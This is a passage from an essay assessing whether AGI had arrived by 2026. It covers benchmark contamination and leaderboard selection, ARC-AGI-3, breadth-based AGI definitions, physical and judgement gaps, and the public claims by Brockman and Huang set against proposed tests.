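Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test on which AI reached 81% in 2025. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, after checking 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working programs. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised solutions raise a model's score above its real ability, while tests that reject correct programs lower it. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that isn't public, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with over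 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems were also harder.

Companies can distort leaderboards even when the model doesn't cheat. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that some developers privately entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. If a company tried 20 equally good versions and luck typically moved each rating by 10 points, the highest rating would be about 19 points too high on average.

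Their deeper objection is that even a fair benchmark is a fixed sample, so a high score can't show how a system will perform when circumstances change. They expect tests with hidden, constantly renewed material to show that machines cannot cope with sequences "absent from their training material".

ARC-AGI-3 is close to the test Landgrebe and Smith ask for, except that ARC Prize doesn't constantly renew it. ARC Prize scores models on unpublished games, and Astra had solved nearly all of them five weeks before the date on Landgrebe and Smith's essay. They could reply that companies can practise on the public games and on imitations. Some outside researchers likewise attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The objection about practice doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no proof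 to practise on.

These results are strong evidence against the prediction that machines will fail whenever the material is new. But games and proofs have fixed rules, so the results don't settle the wider claim, which concerns situations without fixed rules, such as a long conversation or a business in a changing market.

### Memory, hands and judgement

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure breadth directly. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it divides intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Current systems were especially weak at storing long-term memories.

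Averaging can hide a weakness like that. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90%, but an employee who forgot each day's work by the next morning would not keep most jobs for long. A better test of generality might use the lowest of the ten scores as well as the average.

Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn a lot during a task and keep little of it. Astra invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. In a further experiment where it could run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, for example, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. But Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) observes that Astra discards its notation after use and can't build on it from one task to the next. Developers can save a model's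 notes and feed them back in later, which may be enough for many jobs. Tests that consist of separate games can't show whether it would be enough for a job that takes a year to learn.

These tests mostly leave out physical work. The AGI Society's list of proposed tests includes benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars, as well as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Waymo's cars already drive without anyone at the wheel, but they run on a specialised system that can't do any other job. Astra works through a computer, so its scores don't show how well it would handle physical tasks. This gap matters little for definitions of AGI that exclude physical work, but it matters for HLMI, which includes all of it.

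Reliability is a problem even in desk work, as the gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons shows, and so is judgement. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop that an AI manages on its own. In its first four months, the shop lost $62,000 and fell behind on the rent, and the AI let staff take leave without question. Many new shops lose money under human managers, so the unpaid rent and unquestioned leave are better evidence of poor judgement than the loss. This is a single case, but it involves the sort of open-ended work that benchmarks tend to leave out.

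### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing beforehand, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term AGI no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or spiritual concept. Huxiu explains that reaching AGI would once have triggered a clause in the agreement, but the companies have replaced that clause with a fixed term. Brockman could therefore say that AGI had arrived without triggering it.

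Jensen Huang was blunter, writing on X three days later that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and that his post also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. Nvidia and Crusoe both profit from the belief that spending on chips and data centres produces AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI companies, answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester accuses the critics of raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. Both complaints have some merit.

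AGI Society likewise found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition or a test, and it notes that no test is generally accepted. It therefore compared Astra with the tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed. It relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. It adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

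Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he drew up in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. They agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as saying, around the time of Astra's launch, that as far as he knew, no AI had yet completed any of them. The list includes writing Pulitzer-level books and making Nobel-level discoveries, so Forrester has a point about superintelligence. But it also includes mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and converting any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. After ARC-AGI-3 and the year's proofs in Lean, AI looks close to both, though neither result covers the full range that the tasks require.

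Google DeepMind has proposed a scale of AGI levels instead of a single threshold. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" AGI would outperform half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one would outperform 90%. In a 2025 update, DeepMind classified existing systems as "emerging" AGI, the level below "competent".

The table sets the evidence beside several of these standards.

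| Standard for AGI | Evidence | Forecast or fact |
|---|---|---|
| A system that can attempt almost anything in language (Agüera y Arcas) | The first large language models could | Fact for several years |
| Learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Astra did so on ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's memory features | Fact, but ARC Prize does not accept it as proof of AGI |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | Not reached in the 2025 update | Open for Astra |
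| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored 57%, according to Hendrycks and colleagues | Forecast when they published; open for Astra |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | None, by Marcus's account in September 2026 | Forecast |
| Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Astra has no body | Forecast |
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Weak on physical work and reliability | Forecast |

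Huxiu argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves that it hasn't, because the dispute would end once a machine crossed the threshold. But people who disagree about where the threshold is can keep disagreeing after a machine has passed most of the proposed ones. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI arrived years ago, and the dispute has continued since.

The choice of definition also limits what anyone can infer from a declaration like Huang's. If Astra counts as AGI because it learns new games as fast as people do, then AGI exists, but that doesn't show that a machine will ever do every job more cheaply than a person. Someone who announces that AGI is here and then describes a world without human work has changed definitions and needs separate evidence for the second claim.
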